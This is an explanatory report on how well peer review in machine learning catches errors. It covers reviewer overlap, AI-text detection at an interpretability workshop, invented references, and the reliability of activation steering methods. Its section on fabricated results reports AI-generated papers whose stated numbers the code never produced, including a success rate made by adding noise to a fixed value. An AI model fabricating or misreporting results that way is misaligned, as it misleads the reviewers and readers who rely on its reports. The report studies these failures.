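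total issues ≈ *S* + ((*m* − 1)/*m*) × *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1))

*S* is the number of issues raised so far, *m* is the number of reviewers, *f*₁ is the number of issues that only one reviewer raised, and *f*₂ is the number that exactly two raised. If eight reviewers raise 27 issues, of which 22 were raised by only one reviewer each and 3 by exactly two, the formula adds about 51 unseen issues, for a total of 78. The estimate is high because nearly every reviewer raised something new, so another reviewer probably would too.

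| | Share of issues that the paper's reviewers raised | Share of issues that a larger pool would raise |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 6% |
| One committee of three or four | 57% | 18% |
| All of the paper's reviewers | 100% | 31% |

The 6% is not directly comparable to the three in ten at the *BMJ*. Schroter's team chose nine serious errors, whereas the NeurIPS issues include requests for clearer figures, matters of taste and mistaken criticisms. A reviewer who reported only a fatal flaw would have done the job while covering about 1% of the issues.

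The formula's estimate of the total also rises if Grok fails to match two reviewers' different wordings of the same point, because it then counts one shared issue as two. Missed matches would also lower the measured overlap between committees. The other committee raised 34.3% of reviewers' claims at some level of detail, and 11.9% in effectively the same form.

### Whether the criticisms were right

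Grok also checked the claims against the text for 101 of the papers. The most informative are what Liu and colleagues call concrete claims, which can be checked using the paper alone, such as a complaint that the authors never explain how they chose a setting. Grok judged 34.1% of these to be supported, 18.2% to be refuted by the paper, and the rest unclear.

Grok could label a criticism refuted only if it quoted at least eight consecutive words from the paper, and software checked that the quotation appeared there. This prevents invented quotations, but a real quotation can still fail to answer the criticism. In a test, Grok gave the right verdict on 48 of 50 artificial criticisms. Each criticism was that a paper had left out a particular sentence, which is easier to check than most of what reviewers write.

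The bigger problem is that Grok read the final papers, while the reviewers had read the submissions. In the honesty paper, Grok would find the refusal counts that the authors added after review and mark the reviewer's complaint that they were missing as refuted, even though the reviewer was right and had improved the paper. Of the criticisms Grok marked as refuted, 89% alleged that something was missing, so this could have happened often. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem but could not measure it without the original submissions.

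Grok's rules also made it harder to uphold a correct criticism. Grok could confirm that something was missing by searching for it, but it could not uphold a complaint that a number in a table was wrong or that a step in a proof did not follow. The 34.1% therefore underestimates how often reviewers are right, and the 18.2% could be too high or too low.

Criticisms raised by both committees were no more likely to be correct than those raised by only one. The rates at which Grok upheld and refuted claims each differed by no more than 0.8 percentage points between claims that the second committee shared and claims that it did not. Area chairs, however, were more likely to mention an issue when more reviewers raised it. Their decision notes included 5.7% of the issues raised by one reviewer, 27.1% of those raised by two, and 56.5% of those raised by three or more. Correct issues were not visibly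 more likely to appear in the notes, and Liu and colleagues conclude that area chairs filter issues by consensus rather than truth.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Grok counted a criticism as refuted if the authors fixed the real problem it raised, so its labels don't cleanly separate correct criticisms from incorrect ones. Area chairs may also leave a criticism out of the decision note because the rebuttal answered it. Still, someone who reads only the decision note will usually not learn that a single reviewer asked an awkward question about a steering vector.

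### Telling a careful review from a long one

An area chair could give more weight to the most careful review if they could tell which one it was. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested how well people at NeurIPS 2022 could do this. They made a longer version of each of ten reviews by repeating the summary, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the multiple-choice answers in full. This increased the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding any new content.

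The researchers then randomly gave one version or the other to 458 people who had reviewed or chaired other papers at the conference. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 out of 7 for quality, and the originals 3.73. Padding most affected ratings of whether a review covered everything it should. Area chairs and their equivalents also rated the padded reviews higher, by 0.39 points.

Goldberg and colleagues also collected ordinary ratings of nearly 10,000 reviews. When two people rated the same two reviews and each had a preference, they disagreed about which was better 28% to 32% of the time. Authors rated reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.4 points higher than reviews that recommended rejecting it, even when the reviews were of similar length and other people had rated them about equally.

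The participants were volunteers who knew their ratings had no consequences, so an area chair with a decision to make may read more closely. Some evidence also suggests that ratings track error detection. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 1990s medical study in which editors rated reviews of a fictitious paper with known flaws, and reviewers who reported more of the flaws tended to get somewhat better ratings. Still, counting planted errors is a much safer way to judge a change to reviewing than asking people whether the reviews got better.

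### Errors in published papers

Searching accepted papers for errors can also show what reviewers miss. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. A second copy of the model removed false alarms and marked the mistakes that might be substantive.

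| | ICLR, 2018–2025 | NeurIPS, 2021–2025 | TMLR, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers checked | 1,600 | 500 | 400 |
| Mistakes flagged per paper | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Papers with a possible substantive mistake | 24% | 31% | 36% |

More than half of the mistakes were in mathematics or formulas. NeurIPS papers averaged 3.8 mistakes in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Part of the rise could come from longer files, because NeurIPS began requiring appendices in the main file during this period, but the count also rose when the researchers checked only the first ten pages. Length differences may also explain why TMLR has the highest counts despite its focus on evidence.

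The researchers checked 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. Several false alarms came from software that had misread the page, for example by dropping a square root. To estimate how many mistakes the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held across all 2,500 papers, the real average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper.

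Most of these mistakes do not affect a paper's conclusions. The human checkers called 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, but they looked only at papers in which GPT-5 had already flagged at least one substantive mistake, so the share across all papers must be lower. "Substantive" also covers anything that might seriously confuse a reader, such as a dataset described as a hundred times larger than it is. Far more serious cases include an ICLR 2020 paper in which one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results, and an ICLR 2021 paper with a theorem that was false as stated.

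Bianchi and colleagues did not count how many papers have a wrong main conclusion, and their method could not have done so for most steering papers because they told the model to ignore experimental design. It might detect that the honesty paper reported a fall of 18 points in one place and 16 in another, but it would not check whether the vector made the steered model honest or cautious.

### Sorting the faults of a steering paper

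A reviewer can often see that a test is missing, but can seldom tell what it would have found. The table applies this distinction to faults a steering paper might easily have.

| Possible fault | What a reader can see | What takes more work to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Weak baseline | Which alternatives the authors tried, and how hard they tuned them | Whether a well-tuned alternative does as well |
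| Few prompts | The number of prompts and the margin of error | Whether the effect holds on other prompts |
| One model | That there is only one | Whether the method works on others |
| Chosen examples | Whether the authors explain how they chose them | How typical the examples are |
| Unsupported mechanism | Which controls are missing | How the controls would turn out |
| Faulty code | Usually nothing | Whether the code does what the paper describes |

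For a steering vector meant to make a model more honest, the obvious baseline is an instruction to tell the truth. If a paper leaves this baseline out, any reviewer can object. A reviewer can also see that the comparison is unfair if the paper reports trying 40 combinations of layer and strength for the vector but only one wording of the instruction. But to find out whether a better instruction would match the vector, the reviewer would have to write some and run them.

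A reviewer can use simple arithmetic to check whether a paper tested too few prompts. With 20 test questions instead of 500, a drop from eight false answers to four has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the apparent 20-point improvement could easily be luck. A reviewer is less likely to notice that 500 questions are really ten templates with different names filled in, because that is visible only in the data.

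Readers can learn very little from printed examples about how often a method works. Suppose steering produces a convincingly honest answer 30% of the time. Authors who generate 20 answers would get about six good ones and could fill a figure with the best four. The figure would look the same if the method worked every time. A statement that the authors picked the examples at random would help, although the reader would have to trust it.

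Testing a single model is an error only when the paper's claims extend beyond that model. Checks that catch other mistakes seem to miss this kind of overreach. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), people audited five papers written by AI systems and found that the numbers were almost always right, but some claims covered more methods or settings than the experiments did. Five AI-written papers are a small and unusual sample. For the honesty paper, though, a reviewer can check for overreach just by comparing the title with the list of models.

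The mechanism claim requires the most thought. Two of the categories that Ebadian and colleagues use for flawed experiments fit the honesty paper well. One is measurement mismatch, in which the authors measure something other than what they claim. Counting false answers is a poor measure of honesty if a refusal counts as an improvement. The other is a blocked mechanism, in which the proposed mechanism can't operate under the conditions of the experiment. The paper's 500 test questions are ordinary factual ones, so even an honest model may answer them wrongly out of ignorance. A better test would use questions that the model answers correctly under normal conditions and falsely when it has a reason to lie.

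A reviewer could raise both objections from a close reading of the paper alone, but might not. Reviewers at the *BMJ* missed about seven in ten major errors that could be found in the text.

Some faults are visible only in the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, and several praised the AI reviewers for finding mismatches between the code and the paper. A reviewer who read a steering paper's code might find that the authors chose the vector's strength on the same questions they used for the final result. Conference reviewers can skip the code, so many steering papers may go through review without anyone opening it.

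Other faults leave no trace in the paper. Suppose a bug in the honesty paper's code adds the vector at every layer instead of one. The text, table and statistics would look normal, so adding more reviewers would not help. Rerunning the same code would reproduce the same numbers. To find the bug, someone would have to read the code line by line, or write a new version from the paper's description and get a different result.

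## AI-written papers and reviews at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

The most direct data on how interpretability researchers review one another's work come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. It has met three times, at ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026, and the second meeting drew over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. After reviewing for the 2026 workshop, the programme chairs ran its papers and reviews through an AI-text detector. They had read hundreds of abstracts themselves, often reading one three times without working out what it claimed.

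### From 143 submissions to 801

The workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, with only seven months between the last two editions. Interpretability is a young and popular field that would have grown without AI tools, and the chairs do not estimate how much of the increase those tools caused.

The authorship figures suggest that AI writing may have contributed to the growth in submissions. Single-author papers rose from about 13 in 2024 (9% of submissions) to about 190 in 2026 (24%), which is more than a quarter of the total increase. The share of submissions whose first author was also first author on another submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Single-author papers and papers by these repeat first authors both contained more AI-written text than average. Single-author papers have also increased outside interpretability, with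 a 13-fold rise at TMLR in one year.

The chairs desk-rejected 59 of the 801 submissions, or 7%. They ran two automatic screens, one for abstracts that looked heavily AI-written and one for references to publications that do not exist. One chair then read every flagged paper. The chairs rejected a paper only if its abstract was incomprehensible or its invented references were egregious. Many incoherent papers still reached reviewers, who complained about the time they spent on them.

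### What the detector measures

The detector, Pangram, is a commercial program that detects patterns typical of text from language models. The chairs used version 3.3.2 and closely followed a procedure that NeurIPS (2026) devised for its position paper track, which is for papers that argue for a point of view.

They first extracted the text from each PDF. Pangram then divides the text into windows, of about 250 to 350 words by default, and gives each one a probability of containing AI-generated text. It flags a window if that probability is above 0.75. A paper's score is the share of its windows that are flagged. If the invented honesty paper had 20 windows and Pangram flagged four, it would score 20%. A review has only a few windows, so its score is much coarser.

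A score of 100% means that Pangram found signs of AI in every window of text, but a person may still have written some of the words. When NeurIPS rechecked its position papers with windows of about 100 words, the share scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Part of that drop occurred because smaller windows also make the detector less sensitive. Ten papers written by ChatGPT scored 100% with the default windows but averaged 91% with the smaller ones.

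Pangram measures only the style of the writing. A researcher could spend three months testing the honesty vector, have a chatbot write up the notes, and get a score of 100%. A paper could also score zero even though an AI agent did the whole project overnight, if a researcher rewrote the result in plain prose.

Pangram's chief executive gave the chairs the credits to run the analysis, so tests by people outside the company are especially useful. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested the same version of Pangram on scientific abstracts. It flagged only one of 5,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. But it missed about a third of the abstracts rewritten by the 23 AI models tested, including 6.5% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The researchers did not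 test Anthropic's Claude models.

The NeurIPS chairs also found few false alarms. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability scored 50% or more. In a test on ten passages, Pangram did not flag text that a model had only proofread or lightly edited, or passages in which AI had written 20% or less of the text.

Heavily flagged text at the workshop is therefore very likely to involve AI, but unflagged text may also involve it. One weakness is that the workshop's chairs extracted text with PyMuPDF. Pangram's analysis of ICLR, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), found this software inadequate because it often mishandled line numbers and tables. The chairs added their own code to clean up the text, which may have solved the problem.

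### Which papers reviewers accepted

Pangram flagged less than a quarter of the text as AI-written in more than 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers. Rejected and desk-rejected papers were the most heavily flagged, and ordinary acceptances fell in between. Heavily flagged papers also had a much lower acceptance rate than papers that read as human-written. The result for desk rejections is partly circular because Pangram helped pick the candidates, but reviewers and area chairs decided the rest.

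This is encouraging if AI-written text tends to accompany careless research, since it would mean that reviewers recognised the carelessness. But reviewers may simply dislike the style. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), a study of main conferences, offers some evidence against that explanation. It used one human review of each ICLR paper as a rough measure of the paper's quality, then looked at the other scores. Among weak papers, human reviewers scored AI-assisted ones about a point lower on a scale from 1 to 10. Among strong papers, there was almost no difference. If reviewers were penalising AI prose wherever they saw it, they would probably have given the strong AI-assisted papers lower scores too.

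In its call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), the workshop also welcomes papers already accepted by ICML's main conference. Such papers would probably do well at a workshop and may come from experienced groups that write more of their own text. Some of the difference between spotlights and rejections could therefore reflect who wrote the papers and how finished they were.

Whatever explains the result, it does not validate the spotlights' claims. An expert could write the honesty paper without AI help and still mistake a caution vector for an honesty vector.

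### AI-written reviews of AI-written papers

The detector classified almost every 2024 review as human-written. By 2026, it flagged at least one window in half the reviews and flagged 17% of reviews throughout. The 2024 result suggests that the detector does not often mistake human reviews for AI ones, because if it did, it would have flagged many reviews that year.

The chairs then compared the scores in AI-written and human-written reviews. They counted a review as AI-written or human-written only if the detector classified every window the same way, and a paper as AI-written only if the detector flagged at least 75% of its main text. AI-written papers received an average score of 3.82 in AI-written reviews and 3.08 in human-written reviews.

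To control for differences between papers, the chairs compared scores within each of the 24 AI-written papers that had at least one review of each kind. Scores in the AI-written reviews averaged 1.38 points higher, and all four component ratings were also higher, so the difference in the first comparison did not come from AI-assisted reviewers getting better papers.

With only 24 papers, the size of the gap is very uncertain. If the gap varied between papers with a standard deviation of 2 points, for example, the 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 2.2 points. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size could be 50% smaller or 50% larger than measured.

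The 24 pairs cannot show whether AI-written reviews favour AI-written papers or are generous to all papers, because every paper in them was AI-written. Sharma and colleagues studied over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each document came from a model, and counted it as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. The table gives their results for ICLR, including an experiment in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reviewed papers by itself.

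| How much higher the AI or AI-assisted reviews scored | AI-assisted papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| All papers, adjusted for research area | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Same paper, both kinds of review | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o alone, compared with human reviews of the same paper | 2.25 | 1.62 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted reviews are lenient to weak papers in general, and that AI-assisted papers are more often weak, which would explain the apparent favouritism in the first row. In the second row, which covers 10,945 papers with both kinds of review, the difference between the columns shrinks to 0.10 points and could be due to chance. In the GPT-4o experiment, the extra generosity to AI-assisted papers disappeared among papers that ICLR had accepted, as expected if their explanation is right. However, one of their analyses still found favouritism among papers of middling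 quality.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above human-written papers on the same topics. The researchers showed people the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most strongly preferred the AI-written paper. Across two judgments per pair, people preferred the human-written paper 17 times (56.7%) and the AI-written one 10 times (33.3%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

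General leniency is probably the main reason for the workshop's result too. The gap there is much larger than the 0.34 points in the table, but the workshop's chairs counted only reviews that Pangram flagged as AI-written throughout. Those should be closer to reviews GPT-4o writes alone than to reviews by people who used AI for a few sentences. Reviewers who hand a review to a chatbot may also be less careful or less expert, and might have given a generous score anyway. Reviewers annoyed by an incoherent paper may be more inclined to write the complaint by hand.

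GPT-4o gave nearly every paper an average score between 6 and 7, whatever human reviewers thought of it, so its scores were lenient to weak papers and could hardly help an area chair tell good papers from bad ones. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,000 AI reviews with human reviews of the same papers and found that the AI ratings were also too positive and varied too little, and that the AI reviews often left out weaknesses that people had noticed. Models differ a good deal, however, and GPT-5's ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with each other.

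If one of a workshop paper's three reviews is AI-written, a gap of 1.38 points raises the paper's average by 0.46. That could change the decision on a borderline paper, but most of the heavily flagged papers were evidently still rejected.

### How a workshop differs from a main conference

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop publishes no proceedings and invites work at any stage, including papers still under review at NeurIPS, so authors risk little by submitting unfinished work. The organisers recruited reviewers partly through an open form and had five weeks between the submission deadline and the decisions. The conference gave them space for about 200 posters, so they created a virtual poster category for papers that were good enough but did not fit.

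These conditions probably attract less experienced reviewers and more hurried papers than a main conference does. But the workshop's chairs are specialists in the subject, and the area chair of a steering paper at ICLR may not be. The workshop's figures are good evidence of what people now submit in this field, but weaker evidence of how a main conference would judge those submissions.

AI-written reviews are common at main conferences too. Using a newer Pangram model, Emi's analysis classified 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews, or 15,899, as fully AI-generated. When checked on ICLR reviews from 2022, the model did not classify any human-written review as fully AI-generated. As at the workshop, AI-written reviews gave higher scores, while papers with more AI text received lower ones.

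ICLR ran two detectors of its own on every review. When both classified a review as entirely AI-generated, the organisers told the area chair, who could consider this when judging the review's quality. They did not automatically discard these reviews, because a reviewer may use AI for the wording and still make a sound judgment. ICML was stricter in 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference desk-rejected 497 papers connected with 398 reviewers who had broken its rules on using AI.

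Area chairs use AI as well. Sharma and colleagues found signs of AI use in up to 49% of the summaries that ICLR's area chairs wrote in 2025. Papers with such summaries were somewhat more likely to be accepted than others with similar scores, by an estimated 5 percentage points or so for a paper that would otherwise have a 50% chance. The researchers do not think the area chairs were just following AI recommendations, because GPT-4o recommended accepting far fewer papers than the area chairs did.

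Only 9% of ICLR 2026 submissions had more than half their text flagged, but those submissions date from autumn 2025, and writing habits are changing fast. In samples from another NeurIPS track, which covers datasets and evaluation methods, the share of papers with at least half their text flagged rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026.

### Invented references

A language model can make up a plausible reference to a nonexistent paper. Unlike AI style, this is a definite error that anyone can check. In 2026, ICLR used software to compare each submission's references with bibliographic databases and a web search. The software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs checked the suspicious references and programme chairs then checked them again. ICLR rejected a suspicious paper only after at least three people had looked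 at it.

Reviewers often miss invented references. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that the detection company GPTZero found over 100 in papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025. One paper, on measuring a model's uncertainty, had 15. ACL says its reviewers caught many invented references in 2026, but its final checks still found them in more than 100 accepted papers.

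An invented reference shows that the authors failed to check part of their own paper, which gives readers reason to wonder about the parts that are harder to check. It doesn't make the results wrong, though, and the honesty paper's measurements could be sound even if a chatbot had compiled its bibliography.

### Fabricated results

Made-up experimental results are much more serious, and reviewers can rarely see them. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used an AI coding agent to look for them in 144 AI-generated papers with published code. The agent listed the numerical results and figure labels in each paper, read the code, and ran it where necessary. It classified a result as fabricated if the paper described something the code did not do, or if the paper's numbers did not match the code's output. This definition includes honest bugs as well as invention.

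Of 6,978 results, the agent verified 50.0%, could not check 28.8%, and classified 21.2% as fabricated. In one paper, a table gave a success rate of 85.5%, but the code had generated that number by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. An AI agent could fabricate the honesty paper's fall in false answers in the same way, and the table would look normal.

People checked the agent's verdicts on 30 papers and confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications it had reported. They did not look for fabrications it had missed, so the true rate may be higher.

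Fifty-four of the papers came from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author. Chen and colleagues took all 27 accepted papers with code and a sample of 27 rejected ones.

| Agents4Science | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one fabricated result | 59.3% | 81.5% |
| Results verified | 19.8% | 30.0% |
| Results fabricated | 11.7% | 53.6% |
| Results impossible to check | 68.5% | 16.5% |

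The accepted papers appear to have far fewer fabricated results than the rejected ones, but the agent could not check two thirds of the results in the accepted papers. Among the results it could check, 37% were fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones. Review at this conference apparently favoured papers with less fabrication but still let a great deal through. AI reviewers missed more than 85% of the fabrications the agent found, mainly because they read the paper and not the code. Human reviewers who skip the code would have the same difficulty.

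These rates should not be applied to the workshop, because none of the collections that Chen and colleagues studied was specifically about interpretability, and a paper with AI-written text may report experiments that a person ran carefully. The rates also vary widely between AI research systems. The agent found fabrications in 43.3% of papers from AI Scientist, released in 2024, and in 10.0% of papers from FARS, a 2026 system. Fabrications accounted for 0.4% of the results from FARS.

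### Help for authors and work for reviewers

The workshop's chairs do not want researchers to give up AI, which they point out can run experiments, find bugs and help non-native English speakers write clearly. AI could also make steering papers more reliable and give reviewers better evidence to judge. For example, the tests missing from the honesty paper are tedious for a person but fairly easy to delegate to a coding agent.

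AI can also improve reviews. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR that offered reviewers AI feedback on about 20,000 reviews. Of the reviewers who received it, 27% revised their reviews, which became 80 words longer. Readers judged the revised reviews more informative, but some of that may be due to length, since Goldberg and colleagues found that people rate a review more highly when it is padded. I think this use of AI is more promising than letting it write the whole review, because the reviewer had to form an opinion first.

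The main objection to AI-written papers is that they shift the work of verification to reviewers. An agent can produce a paper overnight, and three or four people then spend hours checking whether it makes sense. The chairs of the NeurIPS position-paper track make this argument about AI-generated text. They desk-rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of their submissions, for breaking a rule that people must write most of the text. They concede that authors who use AI responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who use it irresponsibly, so a rule of this kind will also exclude some good work.

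The added work for reviewers seems the more urgent problem for peer review as a filter on claims. Better research tools help only if authors use them to test their claims, but every incoherent submission takes reviewing time away from another paper. Tired reviewers may then turn to AI themselves, and their scores will separate weak papers from strong ones less reliably.

The workshop's chairs propose that authors should know what is in their papers and be able to defend it. They also suggest publishing rejected submissions with the authors' names, while TMLR has chosen to limit how many papers each person can submit. The chairs asked people who had submitted heavily flagged abstracts for permission to print them as examples, but nearly all refused.

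## Steering methods: what reviewers accepted and what later tests found

Four works released in 2023 shaped much of the later research on steering language models, and two of them received honours at leading conferences. Researchers have since tested the most popular of the four methods on thousands of prompts. Its average effect was usually in the intended direction, as the early papers had reported, but on about a third of prompts it shifted the model's behaviour in the opposite direction.

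### Making a steering vector and scoring it

In contrastive activation addition, the most popular method, researchers make the vector by subtracting one average activation from another, as in the invented honesty paper. They build the contrasting prompts from questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour they want and one that doesn't. They run the model on each question once with each answer attached, and record the activations when the model reaches the answer.

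In Llama 2 7B Chat, the Meta model used in many of these experiments, the activations at one layer are a list of 4,096 numbers for each word or part of a word. With only three numbers and two questions, the calculation for honesty might look like this:

| | Honest answer attached | Dishonest answer attached | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) |
| Question 2 | (4, 1, 2) | (1, 3, 1) | (3, −2, 1) |
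| Average | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 0) |

The steering vector is the average difference, (2, −1, 0). Suppose the model is answering a new question, its activations at that layer are (1, 2, 3), and the researchers have chosen a strength of 0.5. They add half the vector:

(1, 2, 3) + 0.5 × (2, −1, 0) = (2, 1.5, 3)

The later layers then work from the altered numbers. A negative strength pushes the model away from the behaviour.

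To score the vector, researchers usually give the model new multiple-choice questions and look at its logits, the raw scores from which it calculates the probability of each possible next word. For each question, they calculate:

*m* = logit of the answer that shows the behaviour − logit of the other answer

If the honest answer has a logit of 3.0 and the dishonest one has 2.0, the difference *m* is 1.0, and a model choosing between the two would pick the honest answer 73% of the time. Suppose steering raises *m* from 1.0 to 1.7 on this question but lowers it from 2.0 to 1.6 on another. The average *m* rises by 0.15, so the vector would look successful in a paper that reported only the average. The model would still answer the second question honestly 83% of the time, down from 88%, so a shift in the wrong direction doesn't necessarily produce a dishonest answer.

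### The review history of four early works

| Work | First public release | Conference acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Addition | Forum post, May 2023 | Unconfirmed; submitted to ICLR |
| Inference-Time Intervention | Preprint, June 2023 | NeurIPS 2023, spotlight |
| Representation Engineering | Preprint, October 2023 | Unconfirmed |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | Forum post, August 2023 | ACL 2024, two awards |

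The first of these results appeared on LessWrong, in a post on steering GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI language model. The forum's topic page *Activation Engineering* dates the post to 13 May 2023. It drew 97 comments, far more responses than a conference paper gets from its reviewers. Turner, Thiergart and five others (2023) then described the method formally in *Activation Addition*, a preprint they posted on 20 August 2023 and had revised four times by October 2024. They made each steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".

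Gavin Leech's web page for *Activation Addition*, which he co-authored, links to an ICLR submission and includes the text of a version for ICLR 2025. The page lists the paper as a preprint and gives no decision, so the paper should not count as an example of a claim that reviewers accepted.

The ICLR version is far more cautious than the first. In its tests, the "Love" minus "Hate" vector reduced toxic language by 20% on one set of prompts and 6% on another, while the best rival method reduced it by 29% and 37%. On the second set, the vector also raised a measure of clumsy text from 19.3 to 48.0. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not match the best available. They explained that stronger methods had come out since the first version, so ICLR's reviewers may not have caused the change. The abstract of the preprint, now called *Steering Language Models With Activation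 Engineering*, still claims the best known results on removing toxic language and on making negative text positive.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that shifts activations in a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. It shifts them along directions associated with truthfulness, which it finds using a few hundred examples. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method raised the Alpaca model's truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. NeurIPS accepted the paper as a spotlight.

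Li and colleagues also reported that making the model more truthful made it somewhat less helpful, and that adjusting the steering strength could balance the two. They described this tradeoff in their abstract, where any reviewer would see it, whereas the invented honesty paper omitted its refusal counts.

*Representation Engineering* is a paper whose title many researchers now use as the name for the whole field. The paper looks for directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as honesty, then uses them to monitor and change the model. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation behind the work, says in a summary also titled *Representation Engineering* that such traits can be identified as the model produces its output and can be controlled. Papers from 2025 still cite the original as a preprint.

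The paper has been influential even without a confirmed acceptance. Its first author presented it in a 2024 talk, *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, alongside circuit breaking, a later method meant to help models resist attempts to get around their safety training. By September 2025, the field had grown enough for TMLR to publish a survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. In it, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that representation engineering "may" offer more effective and flexible control than prompting or finetuning (training a model further).

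Contrastive activation addition had the most success with reviewers. Nina Rimsky, who also publishes as Nina Panickssery, described steering a model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in a LessWrong post in August 2023. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) followed as a preprint that December and won two awards at ACL, an Outstanding Paper Award and one for work on ethics, bias and fairness. Its main technical change from *Activation Addition* was to average over hundreds of pairs of examples. Rimsky and colleagues tested seven behaviours on two sizes of Llama 2, using multiple-choice questions and written answers graded by GPT-4. Researchers soon adopted the method as a standard baseline, so it is also the one that others have checked most closely.

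### How often steering moves a model the wrong way

The first large check came in July 2024, in Tan, Chanin and colleagues' *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and Alibaba's larger Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 datasets, most of which contain 1,000 questions about one behaviour or opinion. For each dataset, they used 40% of the questions to make the vector, 10% to choose settings and the rest to test it.

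They steered at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line through the resulting values of *m*, and called its slope steerability. A slope of 2 means each extra unit of strength raises *m* by 2, and a negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

Every dataset had some questions with a negative slope, and in several datasets nearly half did. A random vector should push about half the answers each way, so in those datasets the researchers could hardly predict which way their vector would push a given answer. In other datasets, such as one about accepting harmless changes to the model's goals, steering worked well on most questions.

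Part of the variation came from which answer option was the desired one, not from the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had balanced their training examples so that the desired answer was equally often "A" and "B", or "Yes" and "No", but the vectors for some datasets still worked better when the desired answer was "A", and others when it was "B". Such papers invite readers to conclude that a vector represents the behaviour it steers, and this result is evidence against that conclusion. If an honesty vector works mostly when the honest answer is "Yes", it probably represents something other than honesty, or something in addition to it.

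Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, with better results. Datasets that had been easy to steer generally remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 would mean that the order of the datasets did not change. But the average effect was weaker, and some vectors failed after reasonable changes to the prompt. Vectors also carried over somewhat better between prompts that produced similar behaviour without steering. This is a drawback for safety work, because developers often want to steer a model towards something it would not normally do.

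Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would solve the problem. They made vectors from seven types of prompt, some with explicit instructions and some with worked examples, and tested each type on 36 of the same datasets. Every type had a positive average effect, and none was clearly the best. But steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the type of prompt. This share varied much more between datasets, from 3% to 50%.

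Each dataset had 500 test questions, or 18,000 for each type of prompt, so these figures are not the result of a small sample. But they count every decrease in *m*, however small, including many that would not have changed the answer. A developer would also want to know how many answers changed from honest to dishonest, which could be far fewer than a third.

The two studies are also not fully independent. Braun's group used the same Llama model, the same layer and nearly the same datasets as Tan's, and people from both groups had co-written a critique of steering in 2024. Their agreement is good evidence that the first result was not a coding error, but much weaker evidence about newer models or about tasks other than multiple-choice questions, which both groups list as a limitation.

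Braun (2025) extended this work in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis released as a preprint in 2026. To study why some behaviours are easier to steer than others, Braun used cosine similarity to measure how closely the difference for each training question matched the direction of the average difference. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For the two questions in the honesty example, it is 0.63 and 0.96. Datasets with higher values had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate clusters.

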